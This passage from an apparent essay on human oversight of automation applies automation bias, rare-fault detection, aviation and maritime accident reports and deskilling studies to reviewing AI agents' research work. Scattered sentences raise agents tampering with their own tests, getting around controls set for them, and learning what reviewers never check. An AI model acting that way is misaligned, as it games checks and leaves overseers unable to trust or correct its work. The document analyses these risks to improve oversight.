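The test was somewhat unfair to pairs, because the second student also had to do 75 multiplication problems and only the first could press the buttons. But a real co-pilot or second reviewer has other work too, so the handicap is realistic. Skitka also cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A second approval may be worth less than it seems if each reviewer assumes the other is reading carefully.

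### Rare faults

For the students in these experiments, the aid made an error roughly once every eight events. If agents keep improving, reviewers will encounter errors far less often, which makes each one harder to catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described what psychologists now call the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

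Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that when targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. They raise their criterion, the signal detection term for how much evidence they need before reporting a target, and they stop searching an image sooner when they have found nothing. Haste may cause some of the misses in simple searches, since people can catch their own misses when allowed to correct their last answer.

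Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave experienced readers of mammograms the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% of the cancers when these were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. This is some of the most useful evidence for research oversight, because the readers were professionals and the cancers were equally hard to see in both settings.

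A lower fault rate reduces the number of faults that get past reviewers unless their miss rate rises by a larger factor than the fault rate falls. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, of which 5% are faulty, and its reviewers miss 12% of the 50 faults, so six get through. Better agents then bring the fault rate down to 0.5%, and the reviewers, who now rarely see a fault, miss 30% of the five that remain, so 1.5 get through on average. Even if the reviewers missed all five, the team would release fewer faults than before.

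People who often see common faults can still miss rare ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If those rates held at the two boundaries, then in 100,000 searches players would miss more items of a 0.15% kind (110 of 150) than of a 1% kind (80 of 1,000). The comparison is rough, since the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. But it suggests that a reviewer who sees ordinary bugs every day could still overlook an agent that has tampered with its own test, because that fault is so unusual.

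Wolfe's team tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. Detection improved only when the team inserted bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. This method also produced more false alarms. A research team might accept those more readily than a hospital can, because rechecking a sound pull request takes an hour or two, while a false alarm in a hospital can frighten a patient.

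### How much to hand over

The experiments so far mostly compare people who have an automated aid with people who don't, or compare two equally automated aids, but AI companies have to decide how much to automate. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action, or carry the action out. For Tom's pull request, an agent could list the experiments with surprising scores, work out that leaked test questions probably explain one of them, recommend removing the filter, or remove it. It could do each with more or less human involvement.

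*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the effects of more automation. They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation worked and to worsen performance when it failed. They named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

For each experiment, the meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every increase in automation went with better performance and −1 if every increase went with worse performance. Routine performance tended to be better with more automation (average tau +0.51, across 16 experiments). After the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, performance tended to be worse with more automation (−0.34, across nine). People also tended to have less situation awareness,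 or knowledge of the system's state, with more automation (−0.29, across 11).

The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose the action. In these experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people who choose an action themselves have to think about the state of the system, much as Bainbridge's operators learned about a plant by running it. If so, a company's staff would handle breakdowns worse when an agent decides what to do about a result than when it only reports the result.

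But no more than three of those six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little data. The method also recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. An experiment in which automation delayed people by a second could score the same as one in which it delayed them by a minute. In 14 of the 18, the participants were students.

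### The dispute over nuclear operators

Students who learned a task that morning may not perform like people who have done it for years. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked manually or with one of three degrees of automation. With more automation, their situation awareness improved, their workload did not change, and they performed no worse when something failed.

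*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed this simulator study and three others. In the most ambitious of the four, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when it ran into problems. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for crews that had lost track of what was happening, and found 17 probable cases. After experts had studied these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how well people dealt with failures, but the participants worked alone and most were engineers. The fourth study failed. The researchers tried to rate how automated six realistic scenarios were, but found that they could justify almost any rating because the degree of automation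 was so hard to separate from the work itself.

Wickens and his co-authors replied that the crews had never faced a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant would not close, but the automated system that helped crews with their procedures kept working properly, so there was no reason to expect it to make them worse at handling the valve. Wickens and his co-authors also objected that, for situation awareness, operators were tested on which measurements were important, when they should have been tested on the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have been too small to detect a decline. It also didn't measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more trouble with being out of the loop when automation was higher.

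Jamieson and Skraaning had partly answered the second point in advance, since their awareness test had responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in an experiment on teamwork. Their answer to the point about the valve is weaker, and that point seems decisive against the claim that the study refutes the lumberjack effect. The statistical evidence for their position isn't strong either. The improvement in situation awareness only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), while the operators' ratings passed it easily.

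Results from other professionals are mixed. The meta-analysis included airline pilots who showed the trade-off and air traffic controllers for whom automation had no effect on any measure.

The nuclear study still matters for AI research because a training run can fail, as the valve did, while the agents monitoring it are working properly. The study gives some reason to think that experienced people with good tools would cope with such a failure. It provides little evidence on whether they would notice that an agent had misread the run, which is the harder problem and the one Priya had.

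### Whether training and experience help

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, mostly when other tasks competed for attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. An experienced reviewer may well know better where to look, but that experience doesn't ensure they will look when many other requests are waiting.

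In Skitka's experiment with pairs, some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither the requirement to check nor the prompt had a statistically reliable effect. A third group learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. The lesson had no effect on errors of omission.

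The difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, and a trained person can remember to check it. When the aid is silent, nothing prompts people to look for a problem, so they have to keep looking all the time. The rare-target effect seems similarly hard to overcome by effort. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it, and that telling oneself the search is important isn't enough.

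Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that several mechanisms can make people miss what an alerting system misses, and that training and new procedures don't address all of them. They doubt that words such as "over-reliance" describe these causes correctly.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If 2% of changes are faulty and automated tests catch 90% of the faults, only about 0.2% of the changes that pass are faulty. A reviewer with little time should spend less of it on these changes than on untested ones. She is complacent only if she checks less than the harm from a missed fault would justify. Her miss rate alone isn't enough to tell whether she does, and training won't help if she already divides her time as well as she can.

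### From an hour to several months

Skitka's first experiment lasted about an hour and Parasuraman's lasted two hours. Many changes in a reviewer's habits take longer to develop. Over several months, a reviewer may learn which mistakes a particular agent tends to make and get better at finding them. She may also approve a thousand good changes in a row and stop expecting a bad one. Both experiments were too short to show whether detection that drops after 20 minutes levels off within a few hours or keeps dropping for a year.

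The experiments probably make oversight look too easy in some ways. The students could check an instruction in a second against gauges that were never wrong. A research reviewer may need an afternoon to check a result and have nothing as reliable to compare it with, and people who skip a one-second check seem unlikely to do one that takes an afternoon. But the experiments also make oversight look harder than it is in research, because the students had no career at stake, knew little about flying, and had to respond within seconds. Researchers can ask a colleague, rerun the experiment, or take a day to decide.

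Jamieson and Skraaning take the strongest view, arguing that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so one can't deduce from a simple task how people will perform in a complex one. That goes too far as a general rule. Researchers first found the low-prevalence effect in artificial searches by untrained people, and later found it in experts reading mammograms in a clinic. But they couldn't have known it would carry over without testing it there.

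The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, draws on experiments with licensed operators, records of their training exercises and laboratory studies of novices, because each has its own weaknesses. An AI company could likewise experiment with its own researchers by planting faults in its agents' work and comparing how many the researchers find in the first month and the sixth. The faults would have to be about as rare as real ones, or the test itself would keep people alert. At one planted fault per thousand changes, a reviewer who checks 160 changes a week would see about four in six months, so the company would need dozens of reviewers to get a clear answer.

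## Accidents and working practice in aviation and industry

Official investigations of real faults in aircraft, ships and refineries show what experienced people do when automation fails, so researchers don't need to plant faults to study this. Investigators have reconstructed some of these events second by second. Unlike the students in most of the experiments, the people in these cases had years of practice, and several had their own lives at stake.

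### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, traces the crash to a fault that lasted about a minute, probably caused by ice crystals blocking the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings dropped sharply, the autopilot switched itself off, and a copilot began flying by hand, at night and in turbulence.

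He pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds or so with nobody touching the controls, and the aircraft roughly kept its height while rolling slowly to the left.

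None of the three pilots mentioned a stall, though they had plenty of evidence of one. A synthetic voice repeated "stall" for 54 seconds without a break, and the airframe shook. The second copilot saw that they were climbing and told his colleague to go down. The captain, who had been resting, came back after about a minute and a half.

The BEA gives several reasons. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screen showed the crew only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back, at times indicating that the pilots should raise the nose. The copilot may have thought they were flying too fast, since his training had linked shaking with excessive speed as well as with stalls. Neither copilot had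 practised flying by hand at high altitude.

The stall warning then became misleading. Below 60 knots the computers rejected the sensor readings that triggered it, so it stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped again. A monitoring tool for training runs would have the same defect if it showed no errors because it had stopped receiving data.

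Bainbridge's account of taking over from the automation fits this accident better than complacency does, because the copilots had to work out within seconds what the automation had been doing and why it had stopped. The crew didn't seem complacent, since they had been discussing the weather and had changed course to avoid some of it.

The BEA also examined 13 earlier flights on which the speed readings had failed in a similar way. No crew followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews didn't identify the problem, yet every flight stayed within safe limits. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew about the icing and were working on better probes. But because a procedure existed and no flight had strayed far from its path, they considered the risk under control and overlooked that crews weren't using it. An AI company could make the same mistake about its approval step if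 its agents' work had so far been good enough not to need one.

### Asiana 214

The crew of Asiana 214 turned off their automatic speed control without realising it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in good visibility, but too high. The pilot flying the aircraft chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude selected in the system, it began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed.

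None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change of mode. Asiana required an approach to be stable at 500 feet. At that height the aircraft was at the correct speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing, its engines were at idle, and it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing. According to slides by NTSB staff, nobody made the required 500-foot callouts, and the monitoring pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the speed had fallen to 110 knots. The tail struck a seawall, and three of the 307 people on board died.

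The speed at 500 feet looked right when checked but would soon be wrong. A reviewer who looks only at an experiment's final score can make the same mistake of relying on a single number.

Extra observers didn't help here, just as a second student didn't help in Skitka's experiment. One of the three pilots was an instructor who was supposed to supervise the man at the controls. Lincoln Daily News reported that the pilot flying had hesitated to abort the landing because he felt the more senior pilot should decide. The NTSB found the instructor's supervision inadequate and, in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), told Asiana that experienced instructors should observe new ones until the new ones proved proficient. Similarly, a junior researcher might approve an agent's work because a senior colleague is also reviewing it, while that colleague is relying on her review.

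The parties disagreed about how much the aircraft's design was to blame. Asiana said the pilots had reasonably believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing replied that crews had made more than 55 million safe landings with the system, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*. That number shows that the design rarely leads to a crash, but not that pilots understand it, since a crew can land safely thousands of times without encountering the HOLD mode at low speed. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, seems to have had the fairest view. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that he thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something "that it wasn't designed to do", and that the pilot's training may have misled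 him.

### The Royal Majesty

Both flight crews ran out of time, but the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had about 34 hours to notice that their ship was off course. It left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains that about an hour later the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot steered by these estimates while the wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west. The next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

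The receiver had chirped for one second when it lost the signal. From then on it showed the letters "DR" and "SOL", which meant it was no longer using satellites. The officers knew what the letters meant, and every hour they read positions off the same small screen to plot on a chart, but all of them said they hadn't seen the letters. The screen was in the chart room, behind the main console where an officer on watch spent most of his time.

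The captain had ordered the hourly plotting as a check on the system. But the officers took the positions from the GPS, which the electronic map also used, so the chart always agreed with the map. An alarm compared the GPS position with one that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the GPS was doing dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm didn't sound. The ship also carried a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The officer on the last watch didn't know that the GPS had failed, and he regarded Loran-C as a backup for that case.

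If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and check independently, 1% of faults get past both. If the second only reads the first one's conclusions, 10% still get past both, and adding more reviewers who do the same doesn't lower that figure.

The ship's officers had further chances as they approached land. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected the one marking the shipping lane. It actually marked a wreck, but sunset glare kept him from identifying it by eye. The officer who relieved him never found the next buoy but told the captain that he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights to him, and later blue and white water ahead, but he took no action. A shallow-water alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it on its harbour setting.

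The captain had visited the bridge often and asked about both buoys more than once. A manager in his position could probably have learned little more by asking, because the officers trusted the same display he did. To find the error, he would have had to check Loran-C himself or tell someone else to.

The NTSB thought that more than three years of reliable service might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. This case resembles AI research more closely than either air crash does. The officers had hours to investigate but didn't, because they saw convincing signs of success and no obvious failure.

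### The Milford Haven refinery

The operators of Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had far too many alarms. On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disturbed the whole refinery, and staff shut down every unit but one. *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government note by Direction risques chimiques, describes how some valves in that unit closed after a low-level alarm. One failed to reopen, although the control room display showed it as open. Several vessels overfilled, and there was an explosion a few hours after the trouble began.

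Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, or one every 2.4 seconds. At that rate an operator can silence alarms but can hardly investigate them. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective and the displays gave them no overview of the process. An overview comparing the flow into the unit with the flow out might have shown them that liquid was building up. HSE also blames poor maintenance, a change to the plant made without a risk assessment, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

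Turan's model describes this kind of overload, but at Milford Haven it set in within minutes, without a long day of routine approvals. A researcher could face something similar if a failing training run set off hundreds of automated alerts. She would probably do best to stop the run before trying to understand the failure, just as the refinery's staff should have shut down first.

### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

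Overseeing AI research is more like certifying an aircraft than flying one or operating a plant, because a regulator supervises the engineering that produces a machine, while pilots and plant operators supervise a machine as it runs. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

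American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees. This makes sense because Boeing has far more engineers than the FAA, and they know the design better. But it means the FAA gets most of its information from the company it regulates.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and it could move the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, allowed it to move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time, and removed the requirement that a second kind of sensor agree. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.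 A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

Deception was only part of the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, spread across groups that had little contact with each other. Parts of the FAA knew about MCAS, but the agency didn't understand it well enough to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

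Boeing's safety analysis also relied on the pilots, assuming that they would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The A330's engineers had similarly assumed that crews would quickly diagnose a loss of airspeed readings. Both designs relied on people as a safeguard, but nobody had shown that they could respond as assumed.

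Delegated checking can work, and the FAA had used it for aircraft with excellent safety records. The lesson is that approval of an early design can carry over to a later one that does much more. If Priya approves a small data filter and an agent later applies it to the whole training set, the company has her approval on file even though nobody has reviewed the wider use.

### The safety record

Flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated, so five disasters are weak evidence against automation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell 39-fold, from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Lincoln Daily News reported that the Asiana crash was the first fatal commercial airliner accident in the United States in more than four years, and the first for the Boeing 777 in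 18 years of service.

Automation isn't the only reason flying became safer. Engines became more reliable over the same decades, and forecasting, air traffic control and training improved. Some of the automation, such as the systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, also helped them to monitor. So we can't tell from the record how much safer automation made flying. But the record does show that putting people in charge of highly reliable machines doesn't have to make a system more dangerous overall.

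Accident reports can't show how common poor monitoring is, because nobody writes a long report about a flight on which a pilot noticed and corrected a wrong mode. Suppose automation fails 10,000 times and crews catch all but ten. All ten accident reports will describe bad monitoring, although crews caught 99.9% of the failures. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the confusion over roles, high workload and reliance on automation in the Asiana accident were familiar from other accidents, but they may be just as common on flights that land safely.

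The crew of Air France 447 didn't follow the airspeed procedure, but neither did the crews of the 13 earlier flights in the BEA's investigation. So that can't be what made the difference, and the copilot's strong and sustained pull on the controls is a better candidate. Someone who read only about Air France 447 wouldn't have this comparison and might conclude that the missed procedure caused the crash.

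Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Readers who know where the Royal Majesty was can easily tell that the red lights its lookouts saw came from Nantucket. The reports also don't show how people would have done without the automation. Ships ran aground before GPS, and officers who plotted every position by hand made mistakes too. Airlines partly fill these gaps by sending observers on ordinary flights to record which errors crews make and which they catch. To know how good its reviewers are, an AI company would similarly need records of the faults they caught as well as inquiries into the ones they missed.

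### What aviation had in place

Aviation's good record came from people and automation working within a system that took decades to build. Pilots need a licence and a separate qualification for each type of aircraft, and examiners sometimes fail them. The captain of Air France 447 did not pass his first test flight on the A330 and trained for another month before passing. Airlines also test and retrain their pilots regularly. But the BEA found that the simulator sessions followed scenarios the pilots more or less expected, so they never practised responding to surprises.

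Airlines and manufacturers collect reports of incidents that did no harm. Such reports led Airbus and Air France to start replacing the speed probes, but they modified the first aircraft only two days before the crash. The reports were less useful for learning what crews had done, because crews often described events imprecisely and the French regulator received so many reports that it struggled to pick out the important ones.

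Inspectors, too, saw only a tiny part of the work. The French authority carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which made 350,000 flights a year. Crews knew what inspectors expected and generally behaved accordingly. Before the accident, inspectors had raised no particular concerns about Air France's crews, but the airline's own review had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly. This is a reason to value honest internal reviews and to doubt that a few announced inspections would reveal much about an AI company.

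Aircraft designs change slowly, so pilots can learn one system over many years and investigators' recommendations stay relevant. The 777 that crashed in San Francisco was a type in service since 1995. Slow change gives people time to discover traps and warn each other, though it doesn't guarantee understanding, as the HOLD mode showed. After a serious accident, an investigator from outside the company publishes the findings. Search teams took 23 months to recover Air France 447's flight recorders from the ocean, and the BEA issued 41 recommendations.

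### Cockpits compared with AI research

AI research has only some of these supports, and the work itself is different.

| | Cockpit, ship's bridge or control room | AI research | Effect on oversight of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Often seconds or minutes | Usually hours or days, but less while agents are running | Easier |
| Undoing errors | Impossible after a crash | Simple for code, expensive for a trained model, perhaps impossible after a release or a security breach | Easier at first |
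| Feedback | Usually quick and physical | Sometimes months late, and a flawed result can look like a success | Harder |
| Volume | One aircraft or plant at a time | Many changes and experiments at once | Harder |
| Change in the system | Over years | Within months | Harder |
| Licensing | Required for pilots and ships' officers | Not required for reviewers | Harder |
| Concealment | Instruments can mislead only through faults or poor design | Agents may exploit the grading or get around a control | Harder |

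Researchers' biggest advantage over pilots is time. They can pause most experiments, call an expert and try again, and the copilots of Air France 447 might well have identified their problem if they could have done the same. Researchers can also run the same code twice with one thing changed, which pilots can't do with a flight. The aviation cases therefore probably understate how well researchers can solve a problem once they know they have one.

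Accidents in aviation and shipping may give too optimistic a picture of whether people will notice errors in AI research. A stalled aircraft shakes and a grounded ship stops, but a model trained on leaked test questions just gets a better score. The Royal Majesty's error lasted so long because the ship was in open water, where a wrong position has no immediate consequences, and the same is true of many errors in AI research. Extra time does little to help a reviewer catch such errors if she spends it on the next request in the queue.

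A team can reverse a bad code change in minutes, but not after the change has affected a large training run. Reviews before such a run are therefore more like a pilot's decision to land than like ordinary code review, and they deserve more time.

Frequent model changes make reviewers' experience less useful. A pilot who has flown the 777 for ten years knows how it handles, but a researcher who has learned which mistakes an agent tends to make may be supervising a different agent a few months later. Better agents will make some of the old mistakes less often, but the previous model's record of safe work is weaker evidence about the new model than 55 million landings are about the next landing.

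The lack of licences is probably the least important difference for now, since AI companies choose their researchers carefully and the Royal Majesty ran aground even though all its officers were licensed. It would matter more if companies gave review work to people who had never done the research.

Concealment by the automated system itself has the least precedent in these accidents. People at Boeing misled a regulator, but the deception did not come from the MCAS software, and none came from the GPS receiver. AI agents have already got around controls that people set for them, as Weber's assistant did. An agent whose training rewards approval could also adapt to its reviewers by learning what they never check, unlike a fault such as the loose antenna cable.

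## Tests of what people can still do without the automation

Researchers can measure how much skill people retain by switching the automation off and watching what they do, whereas accident investigators can only infer how much skill a crew had left when its automation failed. Someone who does badly without the automation may have lost an ability or may never have had it. The term "deskilling" covers both cases, but The Next Web's *Never-skilling* gives the second its own name. The difference matters because an expert can recover a lost skill through practice, but a novice has none to recover.

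### Pilots without the flight computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off.

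The pilots still handled the aircraft well. When they flew the arrival by hand without the flight director, they strayed from their assigned course once in 48 attempts. They made somewhat more speed and altitude errors than with the autopilot, but the differences could have been due to chance. They did worst with some of the automation on. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic thrust working, and 2 of 32 without them. Asiana 214's crew had also been flying with part of the automation on.

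The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with flying. Casner told Inside Science that keeping and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts, which none of them practised any more, instead of letting a computer follow the route. All but one could still tune the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Four read an altitude off the chart and said it aloud but didn't descend to it. Only one pilot avoided all these errors.

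The researchers also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot noticed each time that something was wrong, but many then responded poorly. When the altimeter failed, five pilots never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who made the comparison. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised puzzling failures in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar ones.

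Pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they follow the flight closely while the computer handles it. That's plausible, but some of the 16 pilots may have been less attentive in general and would have done worse in any aircraft.

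Nobody had given these pilots the same test before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment shows what they could do in 2014 but not how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older study that did measure the change. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations.

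Hand-flying skill does fade a little. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues compared airline pilots' manual handling with their flying records and found that recent practice by hand mattered more than long experience. *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, likewise found that recent practice predicted precise flying better than total experience did, and that long-haul pilots, who get less practice, flew less precisely. These results are compatible with Casner's because these studies used finer measures, while Casner's counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. If the same holds for research, a reviewer who has stopped writing code may lose some of her skill despite 15 years of experience.

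Reviewing research is more like the skills that held up badly than like moving a control column. A reviewer has to know where a project stands, notice when a number can't be right, and work out why.

### Doctors without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well doctors inspected the bowel without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video. The study covered 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for only some examinations. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI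 arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The true fall probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Other things changed at the same time. A national screening programme stopped in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. So the doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed. Most of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the drop among the 14 men (25.2% to 22.4%) could have been due to chance. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if some of those clinics had done unusually well by chance in the earlier three months.

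With the AI switched on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. This is surprising because such systems have raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. Perhaps the doctors had begun to search less carefully, even with the AI's help. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the fall without any loss of skill. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the adjustment couldn't account for every difference between the earlier and later patients.

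In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the job. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to this and other letters, called their study "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in Budzyń's study.

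A Norwegian trial with a stronger design found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Their results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. This doesn't rule out a modest loss, but it is evidence against one as large as the 31% fall in odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated for adenomas.

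Differences between the trials could explain their conflicting results. Pedersen and colleagues counted only larger polyps, and a doctor who has become careless might miss the small ones first. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. They had stopped using the AI by the last test, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the AI.

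If so, the Polish doctors probably lost a habit. They had practised for 28 years on average, and it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular AI use makes doctors less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping them. This should not reassure AI companies much, because their human reviewers also work with AI agents and automated reviewers every day, with no year-long break in which old habits could return.

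A third group of doctors, studied by Okumura and colleagues over three years, maintained their unaided detection rates. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". The researchers were more cautious in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). They conceded that the doctors alternated between working with and without AI, which makes its direct help hard to separate from anything they learned from it. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

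### Developers who never learned

The best experiment on skills people never acquire comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once that none of them had used. All had coded in Python for more than a year. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

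In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), people with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without one averaged 67%. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and one that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred such experiments. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been chance. All of them completed the second task, while four people without the assistant didn't. Anthropic supported the research and sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

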